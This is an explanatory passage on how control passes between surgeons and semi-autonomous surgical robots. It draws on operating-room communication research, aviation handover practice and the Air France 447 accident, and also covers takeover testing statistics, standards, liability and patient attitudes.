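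Clanahan and Awad (2023), in *How Does Robotic-Assisted Surgery Change OR Safety Culture?*, warn that the surgeon may not notice a colleague leaving the room or a change of shift unless someone announces it. The bedside team could just as easily miss a swap between two surgeons. Many teaching hospitals have two linked consoles, and usually only the trainer or the trainee has control at any moment. The two talk through microphones, but the speakers are muffled and the rest of the room often can't understand them. Nobody seems to have measured how often a swap goes unnoticed, but the instruments look the same whichever surgeon is moving them, and they will look the same when software is moving them.

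Teams make up for some of this separation with nonverbal communication. Wong and Crowe (2023), in *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, report that 66% of the interaction between surgeon and assistant was nonverbal, since both could see the instruments on a screen. The figure was 50% between the assistant and the scrub nurse, who can face each other, and 25% between the surgeon and the scrub nurse. *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery* describes a 75% increase in speech when the surgeon can't see the nurse, but this is probably a misreading of the same result, because if 25% of the interaction was nonverbal, the other 75% was spoken.

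Sliding autonomy could make these silent cues less reliable. An assistant who sees the surgeon move a gripper towards a vessel can guess that a clip comes next. If the robot might be moving the gripper, the assistant first has to work out whether the surgeon or the robot is controlling it.

Speech can also cause problems. Wong and Crowe describe nine kinds of communication disruption, including misunderstandings, unacknowledged requests and microphone trouble. The most frequent was repetition, because the assistant and scrub nurse couldn't hear the surgeon or didn't know which of them the surgeon was addressing. Only 47% of surgeons' requests were complete, and staff acted faster on those. Even a clear instruction can mislead if it contains "left" or "right", because the surgeon and the assistant see the patient from different sides. The planner in the gallbladder experiment issued instructions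 about the "left tube", which would be risky to read aloud to the whole room. "Cystic duct" would be safer because it means the same to everyone.

The research doesn't provide an overall failure rate. Nyein, Canady and colleagues (2025), in *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery*, reviewed 54 studies and found that "communication" could mean anything from delays of a certain length to a personal rating of quality.

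*Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a study in which each standard-deviation decrease in perceived communication quality was associated with 51 mL more blood loss and 31 more minutes of operating time. This doesn't prove that communication caused the difference, because difficult operations take longer, cause more blood loss and strain communication.

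A trial of headsets offers more direct evidence. In *The impact of a wireless audio system on communication*, Tsafrir, Janosek-Albright and colleagues (2020) compared 68 robotic operations without headsets to 69 later ones with them at a US health system. The teams had five to ten members, and about half of the teams had eight or more. With headsets, the average rating for hearing clearly rose from 7.2 to 9.0 out of 10, and people reported less need to repeat themselves. Operating time, blood loss and complications didn't change significantly. Because the staff knew when they were wearing headsets and the headset operations all came second, enthusiasm or practice may explain part of the improvement.

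A simpler remedy is read-back, in which the person who receives a message repeats it and the sender corrects any mistake. Clanahan and Awad note that read-back improved the transfer of information in other medical teams, but that nobody had studied it in robotic surgery. No such trial seems to have appeared since. The practice is still sensible, because an assistant who repeats "arm two" when the surgeon said "arm three" exposes the error before anyone acts on it.

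### Speech, screens, sounds and force

A robot can show a change of control in several ways. The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Channel | Speed | Who receives it | What drowns it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 2 to 4 seconds for a short sentence | Everyone who can hear | Noise, muffled speakers, other conversations |
| Screen | Immediate, but only when someone looks | Everyone with a clear view | Clutter, or a robot arm in front of the screen |
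| Tone | Under a second | Everyone who can hear | Other alarms |
| Force on the hand control | A fraction of a second | The surgeon only | Forces from tissue, or a hand that isn't on the control |

Noise is an obstacle to spoken announcements. In Tsafrir and colleagues' operations without headsets, the noise at the bedside exceeded 70 decibels, about the level of a vacuum cleaner, for 15% of the time, so about one in seven announcements made at random times would begin during such noise. A tone is easier to hear but carries little information, and after an hour of beeps from other equipment, staff may not remember what it means.

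Force is the best signal for the surgeon, and it helped the students in Papenmeier and colleagues' study notice failures. But an assistant can't feel it, so it can't be the only signal.

Aviation combines channels for the same reason. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires cockpit warnings and cautions to reach pilots through at least two senses (FAA, 2013). In surgery, a distinct tone could draw attention to a change of control, while coloured labels on every screen showed who controlled each arm. The labels would remain after the tone stopped, which would help anyone who had been out of the room.

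The labels also have to show what is really happening. Under US rules for airliners, a switch's position doesn't count as an indication of the autopilot's mode, because a pilot may have selected a mode that the system hasn't entered. A surgical pedal could mislead in the same way. When the robot used in the live-pig operation froze for 3.7 minutes, the console kept sending commands. A label based on those commands would have shown the surgeon in control of instruments that weren't responding.

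### Robots that announce their next action

A robot can also state its plan before it moves. Axel Krieger told Medical Design Briefs in 2025 that the gallbladder robot would announce, for example, "I will now place the clip on the artery", and the surgeon could reply, "No, clip the duct first." The magazine calls the robot STAR, but it describes the SRT-H experiment. The robot learned from these corrections during training. It needed no corrections in the later test on eight gallbladders, so the test can't show how well a surgeon would catch a wrong announcement during an operation.

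Announcing each step lets the surgeon correct a mistake before it reaches the patient. Krieger argues that a silent robot would leave the surgeon guessing what was about to happen. The announcements add little time in routine work. At 150 words a minute, the example announcement takes 3.6 seconds and the reply 2 seconds, so announcing and answering all nine surgical steps of the clipping and cutting phase would take less than a minute. However, a surgeon who has heard many correct announcements may start agreeing without listening.

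The same dialogue is too slow during a bleed. Suppose the robot has to suction the blood, move the bowel aside, find the vessel, press on it and apply a clip. If it announces each step and waits for a reply, the talking alone takes 28 seconds, longer than the 20-second takeover in the earlier example. A patient bleeding at 200 mL per minute loses another 93 mL in that time. The plan may also be out of date by the time the surgeon answers, because SRT-H's planner made a new decision every three seconds and each exchange of nearly six seconds would span about two decisions.

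A robot can avoid this delay if the surgeon approves some actions in advance. Stopping and holding still is the obvious action to approve, since the robot can do it first and explain afterwards. The robot should still wait for the surgeon's answer before cutting.

Navab and Jiang (2026), in *Dyadic Partnership(DP)*, propose a much fuller conversation, in which robot and surgeon discuss and agree on decisions as a pair. The robot would show alternative plans, the likely outcome of each and its own uncertainty, much as a self-parking car displays its surroundings and intended path. It could also communicate through sound, speech and force, and would watch the surgeon's gaze and movements to infer the surgeon's intentions. Navab and Jiang concede that it is sometimes important to act fast, in which case the robot should involve the surgeon as soon as possible.

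The proposal is a research programme and has not been tested as a system. Navab and Jiang acknowledge that the field has no widely accepted way to evaluate how robots interpret intentions or manage shared control. They also cite an evaluation in which software that generates realistic surgical video failed to respect basic principles of surgery, so a robot could present a convincing picture of a bad plan. The proposal also focuses on the robot and surgeon, leaving out most of the people in the operating room. If the robot and surgeon agree on a change of plan through gaze and a gentle force on the hand, the assistant may not learn of it until later.

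*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) predicts "surgical co-pilots", AI systems that would follow the operation, advise on decisions and assist through robots. They could tell everyone which step is under way, so that nurses could prepare for the next one. The article warns of confusion about who is "in charge" when a decision comes from software and the surgeon's authority is diluted. It expects surgeons to remain the leaders, with scrub nurses supervising the robots that assist them. That would put two supervisors and at least two machines around one patient, so a call of "stop the robot" would be ambiguous.

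The name "co-pilot" may also encourage too much trust. A human co-pilot can land the aircraft if the captain collapses, but no surgical AI can yet finish an operation on a patient if the surgeon collapses.

### How pilots take over from an autopilot

Airline pilots have dealt with a simpler form of this problem for decades, and their roles are assigned before anything goes wrong. Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), one person at a time is the "pilot flying" and is responsible for the aircraft's path, whether the autopilot is on or off. The other pilot monitors and must be ready to intervene. The FAA used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". According to ACT ARC, an advisory committee on airline training, the FAA began to emphasise "pilot monitoring" in 2003 because it makes more sense to name pilots by what they do.

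If the autopilot disconnects, the handover should go roughly as follows.

1. Both pilots receive a visual and an audible warning. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight guidance system* rule requires this warning to be distinct from every other in the cockpit. A pilot can also disconnect the autopilot deliberately with a button on the control wheel.
2. The pilot flying takes the controls and says so, and the other pilot acknowledges.
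3. The pilot flying steadies the aircraft while the other pilot monitors its path.
4. The pilots check the mode display, which shows what the automatic systems are controlling. FAA (2017) guidance calls it the source for "who is doing what" and advises airlines to decide when pilots should read changes aloud.
5. Once the aircraft is steady, the pilots work out why the autopilot disconnected and follow the appropriate procedure.

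Pilots use a more formal exchange when one hands the controls to the other. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) followed numerous accidents in which pilots, especially students and instructors, misunderstood who was flying. The instructor says, "You have the flight controls." The student replies, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first sentence. The FAA also recommends looking to check that the other person has the controls. When handing them back, the student keeps flying until the instructor has claimed them, so that someone is always flying.

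In an emergency, the instructor takes the controls and calmly announces, "I have the flight controls." Surgery could adopt the same two forms. During a bleed, the surgeon would make one short announcement and take over without waiting for a reply, while a handback to the robot can wait until the full exchange is complete.

### Where surgery differs

| | Airliner in cruise | Robotic operation |
|---|---|---|
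| Time available | Often minutes, but sometimes less than one | From about a second for a misdirected blade to several minutes for a slow bleed |
| Who must know | Two pilots sitting side by side | Five to ten people, one of them with their head in a console |
| What changes hands | One flight path | Several instruments and a camera, possibly one at a time |
| Standard phrases | A short exchange that pilots learn in training | None in general use |
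| Stable state | Steady flight, if the pilots can maintain it | Holding still, but an open vessel keeps bleeding |

The surgical announcement is harder to word because more people and instruments are involved. "I have the controls" is enough in a cockpit because there is one aircraft to fly. In an operating room, the same phrase doesn't make clear whether the robot is still holding the bowel. Surgeons need a phrase that names the arm, and the assistant has to know the arms by the same names.

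Aviation is a little more complicated than the table suggests. The autopilot steers, a separate system sets the engine thrust, and a third, the flight director, displays guidance for the pilot to follow. The FAA's 2022 guidance lists five on/off combinations of these systems as examples for pilots to practise. Each system also has several modes, and the FAA's 2017 guidance treats mode confusion as a continuing weakness, despite the displays and callouts.

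Surgeons may also have an advantage over pilots because they can usually see the instruments and tissue on the screen, while pilots at night depend on cockpit readings that may be wrong. Surgeons lose this advantage when blood covers the lens.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The aircraft then lost reliable speed readings, according to the final report from the French accident investigators, the BEA.

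At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, with visual and audible warnings. The pilot flying said, "I have the controls," and the other pilot acknowledged. This part of the handover went as it should, and both pilots knew who was flying.

The pilots didn't know why the autopilot had disconnected. The warning was much more noticeable than the speed readings that had caused it, and they received no message that those readings were unreliable. The flight computers had also switched to a mode with less protection against a stall. The monitoring pilot read this out among other messages, but the pilot flying may not have taken it in.

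The pilot flying pulled the nose up too far and never explained what he was trying to do. His colleague couldn't easily see this because an Airbus pilot steers with a small sidestick. The colleague noticed from the instruments that the aircraft was climbing and asked him to descend, then went back to looking for the fault.

A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. A different alert had been sounding for 34 of those seconds, and the BEA concluded that this alert had saturated the cockpit with noise. The pilots may not have recognised the stall warning. The flight director had also come back on in a mode that commanded a climb, and nobody read the mode aloud. The pilot flying may have followed the flight director's bars upwards.

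After about a minute and a half, the monitoring pilot said "controls to the left" and took control. The pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying anything. Later, both moved their sidesticks at the same time. The captain had returned by then but couldn't work out what had happened. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

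Standard phrases and a distinct warning therefore don't guarantee a safe handover. From these, the pilots could tell who was flying, but not what the aircraft was doing or what the person flying it intended. One accident can't show how often this happens, and most disconnections are harmless. But the BEA found that almost all crews who heard the stall warning in earlier incidents also thought it was irrelevant, so the confusion wasn't unique to these two pilots.

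A surgical robot that stops should therefore indicate why. "Camera view lost" and "arm fault" call for different responses, and a general alarm would leave the surgeon to work out the cause, possibly while the patient is bleeding. The alarm should also go quiet once the surgeon has responded, so that the team can hear each other.

The accident also shows the danger of unclear leadership. Before his rest, the captain had only implied that the less experienced co-pilot would stand in for him, and the other co-pilot wasn't there to hear it. After the autopilot disconnected, leadership passed to the more experienced co-pilot without either of them saying so. The BEA describes their cooperation as "willing but chaotic". Navab and Jiang want surgeon and robot to be equal collaborators, but even partners who respect each other can lose time or work against each other if it isn't clear whose decision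 is final. A consultant who leaves the console to a trainee should tell the whole team who now supervises the robot.

### A takeover script for the operating room

The following script is an untested illustration. It continues the 20-second takeover from the earlier example, in which the surgeon decides to act 11 seconds after the bleeding starts. The robot is sewing with arm one and holding the bowel with arm two. Arm three has a clamp and is idle. The team agreed on the numbers and phrases before the operation.

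| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 s | The surgeon presses the stop pedal. The robot holds arms one and two still and sounds a short tone. Every screen shows "robot holding" beside those arms. |
| 11 to 13 s | The surgeon connects to arm three and the camera while saying, "Bleeding. I have arm three." The screens change to match. |
| 13 to 15 s | The assistant replies, "You have arm three," and checks that arms one and two are still. The surgeon is already moving and doesn't wait for the reply. The anaesthetist checks the blood pressure. |
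| 20 s | The surgeon closes the clamp and says, "Vessel clamped. Robot stays on hold." The circulating nurse asks whether to prepare for open surgery. |
| Handback, some minutes later | The robot displays its next stitch. The surgeon checks it and says, "Robot to take arms one and two, next stitch only." The assistant repeats this and adds, "Hands clear." The surgeon confirms, and only then does the robot move. |

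The five-word takeover announcement takes about two seconds, so the surgeon can say it while reaching for the vessel. The screens show the details it leaves out. If what the surgeon says doesn't match the screen, the assistant should say so at once and stay clear of every arm until the surgeon has determined which is correct.

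## Testing a transfer of control and assigning responsibility for it

A robot's success rate gives little indication of how patients fare when it fails. Suppose robot A fails in 5% of operations, and surgeons take over in time in 90% of those failures. Robot B fails in only 2% of operations, but its surgeons have less practice at taking over and do so in time in only 70% of failures. If patients are harmed whenever the surgeon doesn't take over in time, harm occurs in 0.5% of operations with robot A and 0.6% with robot B, even though robot B fails less often.

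### What to measure

A test of the transfer itself should record at least five things.

| Measure | How to record it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the robot asks for help | Time from the start of the failure to the alarm | The alarm leaves too little time to act |
| Time to yield control | Time from the surgeon's command until the instrument follows the hand | The surgeon is ready but the instrument doesn't respond |
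| Instrument motion during the switch | An external tracker follows the tip | The tip moves while the surgeon's hand is still |
| Surgeon's performance afterwards | Time to clamp the vessel, blood lost, wrong tissue grasped | A fast takeover leads to a mistake |
| Obstructed actions | Other surgeons review each movement that a barrier, sensor or lock stopped | The robot blocked a movement the patient needed |

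*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, a 2022 review by Nagy and Haidegger, ranks reaction time among the most useful measures for robots that perform single tasks. It ranks jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, much lower because smooth motion reveals more about a human hand than about a robot. The low ranking is reasonable for judging a robot's stitches, but a test of a transfer of control needs to detect abrupt movements.

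The review also rates the complexity of surgical tasks from 1 to 5, with suturing at 4 and stopping acute bleeding at 5. A surgeon who takes over from a suturing robot because of a bleed therefore has a harder task than the robot had. A fair test would compare this surgeon with surgeons who face the same bleed while operating by hand.

The review found that, as of 2022, studies of surgical automation rarely assessed how well a system hands over control. Since then, researchers have measured parts of the handover separately. Huang and colleagues timed their monitor's alarms. The team that operated on a live pig measured how far the instruments moved on reconnection, though its console had no autonomous functions. Papenmeier and colleagues had students take over from a failing robot. Levendovics and colleagues studied what people did after a takeover, but in a simulated car. No published study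 seems to have recorded all five measures while surgeons took over a surgical task, so the review's finding still largely holds.

### Why eight successes prove little

The gallbladder robot completed its tasks on all eight test organs, and the kidney robot removed the whole tumour in all eight attempts with its final method. If a robot's true failure rate is p, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

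p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight successes, p is 0.31. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all eight.

| Trials without a failure | Example | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Gallbladder robot, kidney robot | 31% |
| 10 | AutoIntervene's takeovers after failed grasps | 26% |
| 101 | Pedal presses and releases in the live pig | 2.9% |
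| 299 | | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | | Just under 0.1% |

A claim that the failure rate is below 1% requires 299 trials without a failure. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the rate is approximately 3/n, which gives 1% for 300 trials. If one trial fails, the total required rises to 473.

Counting tasks instead of whole operations doesn't solve the problem. The gallbladder robot performed 17 tasks on each of eight organs, or 136 in all, which would put the highest plausible failure rate per task at 2.2%. But a robot that fails in 2.2% of tasks would fail at least once in 31% of 17-task operations, the same figure as before. The tasks also weren't independent, because the same robot handled similar organs in the same laboratory.

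Even a 1% failure rate for takeovers may be too high for a widely used robot. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, an industry guide, reports that surgeons performed over 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025. If robots with task autonomy were used on that scale, and 1% of operations required a takeover, a 1% failure rate would mean about 310 failed takeovers a year.

Researchers can't wait for enough takeovers to happen during real operations. If surgeons had to step in during 5% of operations, researchers would need about 5,980 operations to observe 299 takeovers. A simulator can produce a failure in every session without putting a patient at risk.

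### A simulator trial with surprise failures

In a hypothetical trial, 80 surgeons join two cut ends of bowel in a simulator. Half, chosen at random, supervise a robot that sews, and the other half sew by teleoperation. In both groups, the same vessel starts to bleed at an unpredictable moment after at least 20 minutes of normal work, and blood hides the needle. The difference between the groups in time to clamp the vessel shows how much longer surgeons take to respond when they have been watching instead of sewing.

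Each surgeon can be truly surprised only once, so the main comparison should use the first failure, and researchers should tell participants beforehand only that the session may include unexpected events. Later failures can test other situations, such as a virtual barrier in front of the vessel, or a false alarm to show whether the surgeon takes over needlessly. The 2022 review suggests testing robots with simple mishaps such as a dropped object. A dropped needle would show whether the robot asks for help or keeps sewing without it. Because a system that yields control well may still take it back badly, the trial should also include a handback before the robot is ready.

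Assessors should score the clamping from recordings that start after the takeover, so they can't tell which group the surgeon was in. The researchers should also define failure before the trial begins, for example as a vessel still open after 30 seconds. Otherwise they might choose a limit that suits the results.

If clamping times have a standard deviation of about 8 seconds between surgeons, a trial with 40 surgeons per group has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 5 seconds. But the trial would be far too small to show that takeovers are reliable, because even if all 40 supervising surgeons clamped the vessel in time, the true failure rate could still be about 7%. Several hospitals would have to pool their results to reach 299 first surprises.

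Surgeons in a simulator also expect something to happen, and no patient is at risk if they are slow. They probably respond faster than a surgeon on the fifth operation of the day. A system that performs poorly in the simulator is therefore unlikely to do well in a hospital, but a good result is weaker evidence of how it will perform there.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Among technical documents, *Medical electrical equipment* (2017) deals most directly with the person who takes over. The International Electrotechnical Commission wrote it for manufacturers of medical equipment with some degree of autonomy. The report's usability guidance has separate headings for the operator's situation awareness, reaction time and ability to detect malfunctions. The report is still valid, but it only offers guidance, so it doesn't require manufacturers to meet any particular takeover time.

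The working group for IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2019), the safety standard for surgical robots, agreed that the equipment "only assists the surgeon", who keeps some level of control or supervision. Beyond general electrical safety, the standard requires manufacturers to ensure that no unacceptable risk arises if the information needed for surgery deteriorates or if the robot controls its instruments less well. Neither requirement mentions transfers of control, but both seem to apply to them. The first would cover a console that reconnects using an old position reading, and the second would cover an instrument that jumps when the surgeon takes over.

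The standard also defines a protective stop, which halts the robot's motion but lets it resume afterwards. A person or the software can start one, and it can switch off an instrument's energy, such as the cutting current, at the same time. *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) explains the reasoning behind the rules, based on a draft. Chinzei led the project but was not writing on the working group's behalf. Operators of keyhole surgery robots are responsible for watching the movement continuously, and the robot must stop quickly when they ask. Because the surgeon is looking at the endoscope's picture, an assistant or nurse may watch the movement outside the patient's body.

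A robot could satisfy that rule by stopping in a fraction of a second and still take ten seconds to connect the surgeon's hand control. When a patient is bleeding, how quickly the control connects matters more than how quickly the robot stops.

The standard also covers only some barriers. Chinzei places the Mako within its scope but not the handheld NAVIO, because no motorised mechanism positions the NAVIO's tool. PMDA's *IEC 80601-2-77 Ed.1*, a summary by Japan's device regulator, lists the main additions to the general rules as motion control and the risks of using a robot with other equipment.

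A draft second edition, which will replace the 2019 text, is under ballot, according to the International Organization for Standardization's notice *Medical electrical equipment*. DIN's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the German notice of the same draft, gives the draft's date as June 2026 and the deadline for public comments as 28 August.

The United States still has no rules specifically for transfers of control. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists robotically assisted surgical devices among the subjects of planned guidance. The surgeons' society SAGES (2025) argues that the existing device classes suit equipment with fixed functions, not systems whose autonomy varies. Manufacturers often obtain clearance by showing that a robot is equivalent to one already on the market, but this comparison is awkward if the older robot never transferred control.

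In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes stricter oversight as a device acts more autonomously and as its errors become more harmful, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A robot that cuts tissue by itself would rate high on both. The agency also asks whether systems that take several steps with fewer chances for human review need extra evaluation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA is still seeking comment on these ideas, which concern surgical robots only if the robots use generative AI.

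In the European Union, surgical robots come under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors as well as technical faults. Manufacturers must therefore reduce the risk of errors caused by a confusing takeover procedure, but the regulation sets no takeover time. The 2022 review adds that a manufacturer must show that an autonomous system performs at least as well as a human surgeon before selling it.

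The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that a person be able to override a high-risk system or stop it in a safe state. High-risk systems can include AI in medical devices. A safe state is harder to define during a bleed, when stopping the robot isn't enough. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

### Meaningful human control

An override on the control panel doesn't guarantee that the surgeon can use it. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) argues that surgeons need enough time and information to make a judgement and act on it. The paper takes this test from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which the campaign group Article 36 argued in 2013 that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, has no meaningful control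 over the weapon.

What the surgeon must do depends on what the robot does. If the robot restrains the surgeon's hand with a barrier, the surgeon must be able to override the barrier, and must check it more often if software generated it from learned data. If the robot performs a step by itself, the surgeon must supervise it more closely on soft tissue than on bone. If the robot also makes the plan, the surgeon must understand the reasons for it and compare it with alternatives in time to choose between them.

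Ficuciello and colleagues see a problem with automating operations on very small vessels. One reason to automate them is that few surgeons have the skill to perform them, so robots could let less experienced surgeons offer them. But if only an expert can supervise the robot properly, those surgeons can't exercise meaningful control over it. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether special training could prepare them to do so.

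They also suggest that an emergency may justify giving up human control. Their example is severe spontaneous bleeding from an aneurysm, a bulge in a weakened artery, where a robot working inside the vessel might stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon. They call this "restricted unconditional autonomy" and place it between levels 3 and 4. The robot would choose and carry out a plan for one limited task, and the surgeon could not approve or refuse it. In a milder version, the robot's plan would start by default and the surgeon would have a short time to veto it. No robot had this kind of autonomy when they wrote, and they present the idea as a question for debate.

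Jones and Bramstedt (2026) take the opposite position in *The Bot is Up!*. They want the surgeon to be able to override or stop the robot at all times and to remain ultimately accountable. In one of their two fictional cases, a robot misses a treatable tumour while the surgeon isn't involved. In the other, networked robots deliberately cut major blood vessels during hernia repairs. Bramstedt works for the drug and diagnostics company Roche and owns its stock, and Jones is a paid adviser on its ethics board.

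The disagreement is narrower than it looks. The argument from speed supports letting a robot act without permission, but not making it impossible to stop. Waiting for approval can harm the patient, since even a small bleed from a ruptured brain artery can do lasting damage. But a robot that acts at once avoids the wait even if the surgeon can still stop it. Jones and Bramstedt's rule, read literally, would allow such a robot.

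Removing the surgeon's ability to stop the robot as well would be justified only if surgeons interrupted correct actions more often than wrong ones. A startled surgeon could, for example, stop a clamp halfway across an artery. But the robot could respond to a stop command by holding the vessel closed, which would avoid the damage from a half-closed clamp and leave the surgeon in charge. The stronger objection to unconditional autonomy is that the robot may have found the wrong vessel, and blood makes that mistake more likely.

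A rule that lets the surgeon override the robot at any time is incomplete, because an override gives no meaningful control over mistakes that do harm within a second or two. For actions that could go wrong that quickly, the surgeon's control has to come from approving them beforehand.

### Who is responsible when a takeover fails

Surgeons do not become less responsible simply because they operate less. In *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021) argue that surgeons must supervise more as robots do more of the work, and that support staff remain essential. They expect faults to become harder to trace to the surgeon, the staff, the hospital or the manufacturer, and they warn against placing most of the blame on one of them. They also reject holding the robot itself responsible.

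The 2022 review predicts that liability will shift gradually from surgeon to manufacturer as autonomy rises. This conflicts with Jones and Bramstedt's view that the surgeon remains ultimately accountable. Ficuciello and colleagues offer a more precise test, under which a surgeon may be responsible if they neglected their supervisory duties and performing them properly might have prevented the harm.

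Suppose a vessel starts to bleed and the surgeon has 20 seconds to clamp it. After an alarm, an attentive surgeon needs 15 seconds to understand the problem, decide what to do, take back the controls and place the clamp. If the alarm sounds 12 seconds after the bleeding starts, even this surgeon is 7 seconds late, and the delay in the alarm is the main cause. If it sounds after 3 seconds, the attentive surgeon has 2 seconds to spare. A surgeon who first spends 5 seconds finishing a conversation would be 3 seconds late, and would be mainly responsible for the failure.

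The same reasoning gives a rough ethical starting point for dividing responsibility in other cases. A court's decision would depend on the country's law and the facts.

| What went wrong | Who is mainly responsible | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| The robot recognised the failure too late | Manufacturer | The surgeon had already seen the problem and waited |
| The surgeon ignored a timely alarm | Surgeon | The monitor had given many false alarms |
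| The surgeon had never practised a takeover | Hospital | The manufacturer supplied misleading training |
| A barrier blocked the vessel and had no override | Manufacturer | The hospital had disabled the override |
| The team put the barrier in the wrong place | Surgeon and hospital | The software gave them no reliable way to check it |
| The surgeon crossed a correct barrier and cut a nerve | Surgeon | The barrier had repeatedly stopped the surgeon in the wrong place |

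Several rows involve more than one party. If a manufacturer relies on an assistant to watch the robot's arms, as Chinzei's account allows, the hospital has to assign that assistant and leave them free to watch. A hospital that makes the same person handle suction, tool changes and monitoring during a bleed bears some of the blame for what that person misses.

A misplaced barrier feels the same to the surgeon as a correct one, so it would be unreasonable to blame them for missing the error if the robot provided no way to detect it.

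To apply any of these tests, investigators need an accurate record of when the failure began, when the alarm sounded, who controlled each instrument, and when a barrier stopped a movement. A simulator trial would collect mostly the same measurements. The manufacturer shouldn't be the only party with access to the record, because it may show that the manufacturer's product was at fault.

A new EU product liability directive will make some claims against manufacturers easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Under the directive, a court may presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. An injured patient may still have a separate negligence claim against the surgeon or hospital.

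Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer should answer for an injury, and wants the profession to settle such questions before patients are harmed. The American College of Surgeons published the article, but it gives Jacobs's opinion, not the College's position. Jacobs points to aviation, where common standards and certification made flying much safer. Remote surgery makes responsibility harder to assign, since the surgeon and patient may be in different countries.

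Jacobs also writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached level 4 and that robots have removed gallbladders autonomously. This overstates the evidence, because the gallbladder robot did only the clipping and cutting, on organs outside the body. Accuracy matters here for consent, because a patient who believes that robots already do whole operations may misjudge both the risk and the surgeon's role.

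### What patients want to know

Patients can't intervene under anaesthetic, so they have to raise any objections to these arrangements beforehand. For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 adults who had undergone surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The video interviews took place between April and July 2025 and usually lasted 45 to 60 minutes. They combined open questions with ratings of how willing people were to let a robot control different parts of an operation.

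Overall, 56% of respondents were quite or extremely willing to have surgery with a semi-autonomous robot. That share fell to 43% if the robot would control the instruments, and to 14% if it would make decisions that could cause a disability. Nearly all respondents wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over every part of the operation, and all expected the surgeon to be physically present.

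This fits poorly with unconditional autonomy in an emergency, since a mistake while controlling a bleed could easily cause a disability. It also suggests resistance to remote surgery, although some participants thought robots could help people who live far from a large hospital.

Participants wanted to know whether the surgeon or the robot would perform each part of the operation. Some compared this to being told that a trainee will take part. When asked what information they would need, 98% chose how the robot would be used, 88% chose the risk of unexpected complications, and 74% chose how the surgeon would deal with a robot failure. One woman feared a glitch that might come "too late for the surgeon to correct". Others worried that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to finish an operation themselves.

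Fewer than one in ten of the people the researchers contacted took part, and two thirds of participants had a college or postgraduate degree. They were also judging a hypothetical robot, after interviewers had described several of its benefits. The percentages may therefore overstate how willing patients in general would be, but the wish to know who does what is probably common.

Jacobs argues that patients must understand who or what is operating and who is accountable if something goes wrong. Ficuciello and colleagues add that consent may need to cover the surgeon's power to override the robot, and that an engineer could help with technical questions the surgeon can't answer.

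The consent discussion could include a simplified version of the gallbladder table. The patient should also hear that the division of work it shows may change during the operation, and who will decide on any change. If the patient agrees to let the robot act on a bleed before the surgeon approves, the consent form should name that action separately, because agreeing to robotic stitching doesn't imply agreeing to it.
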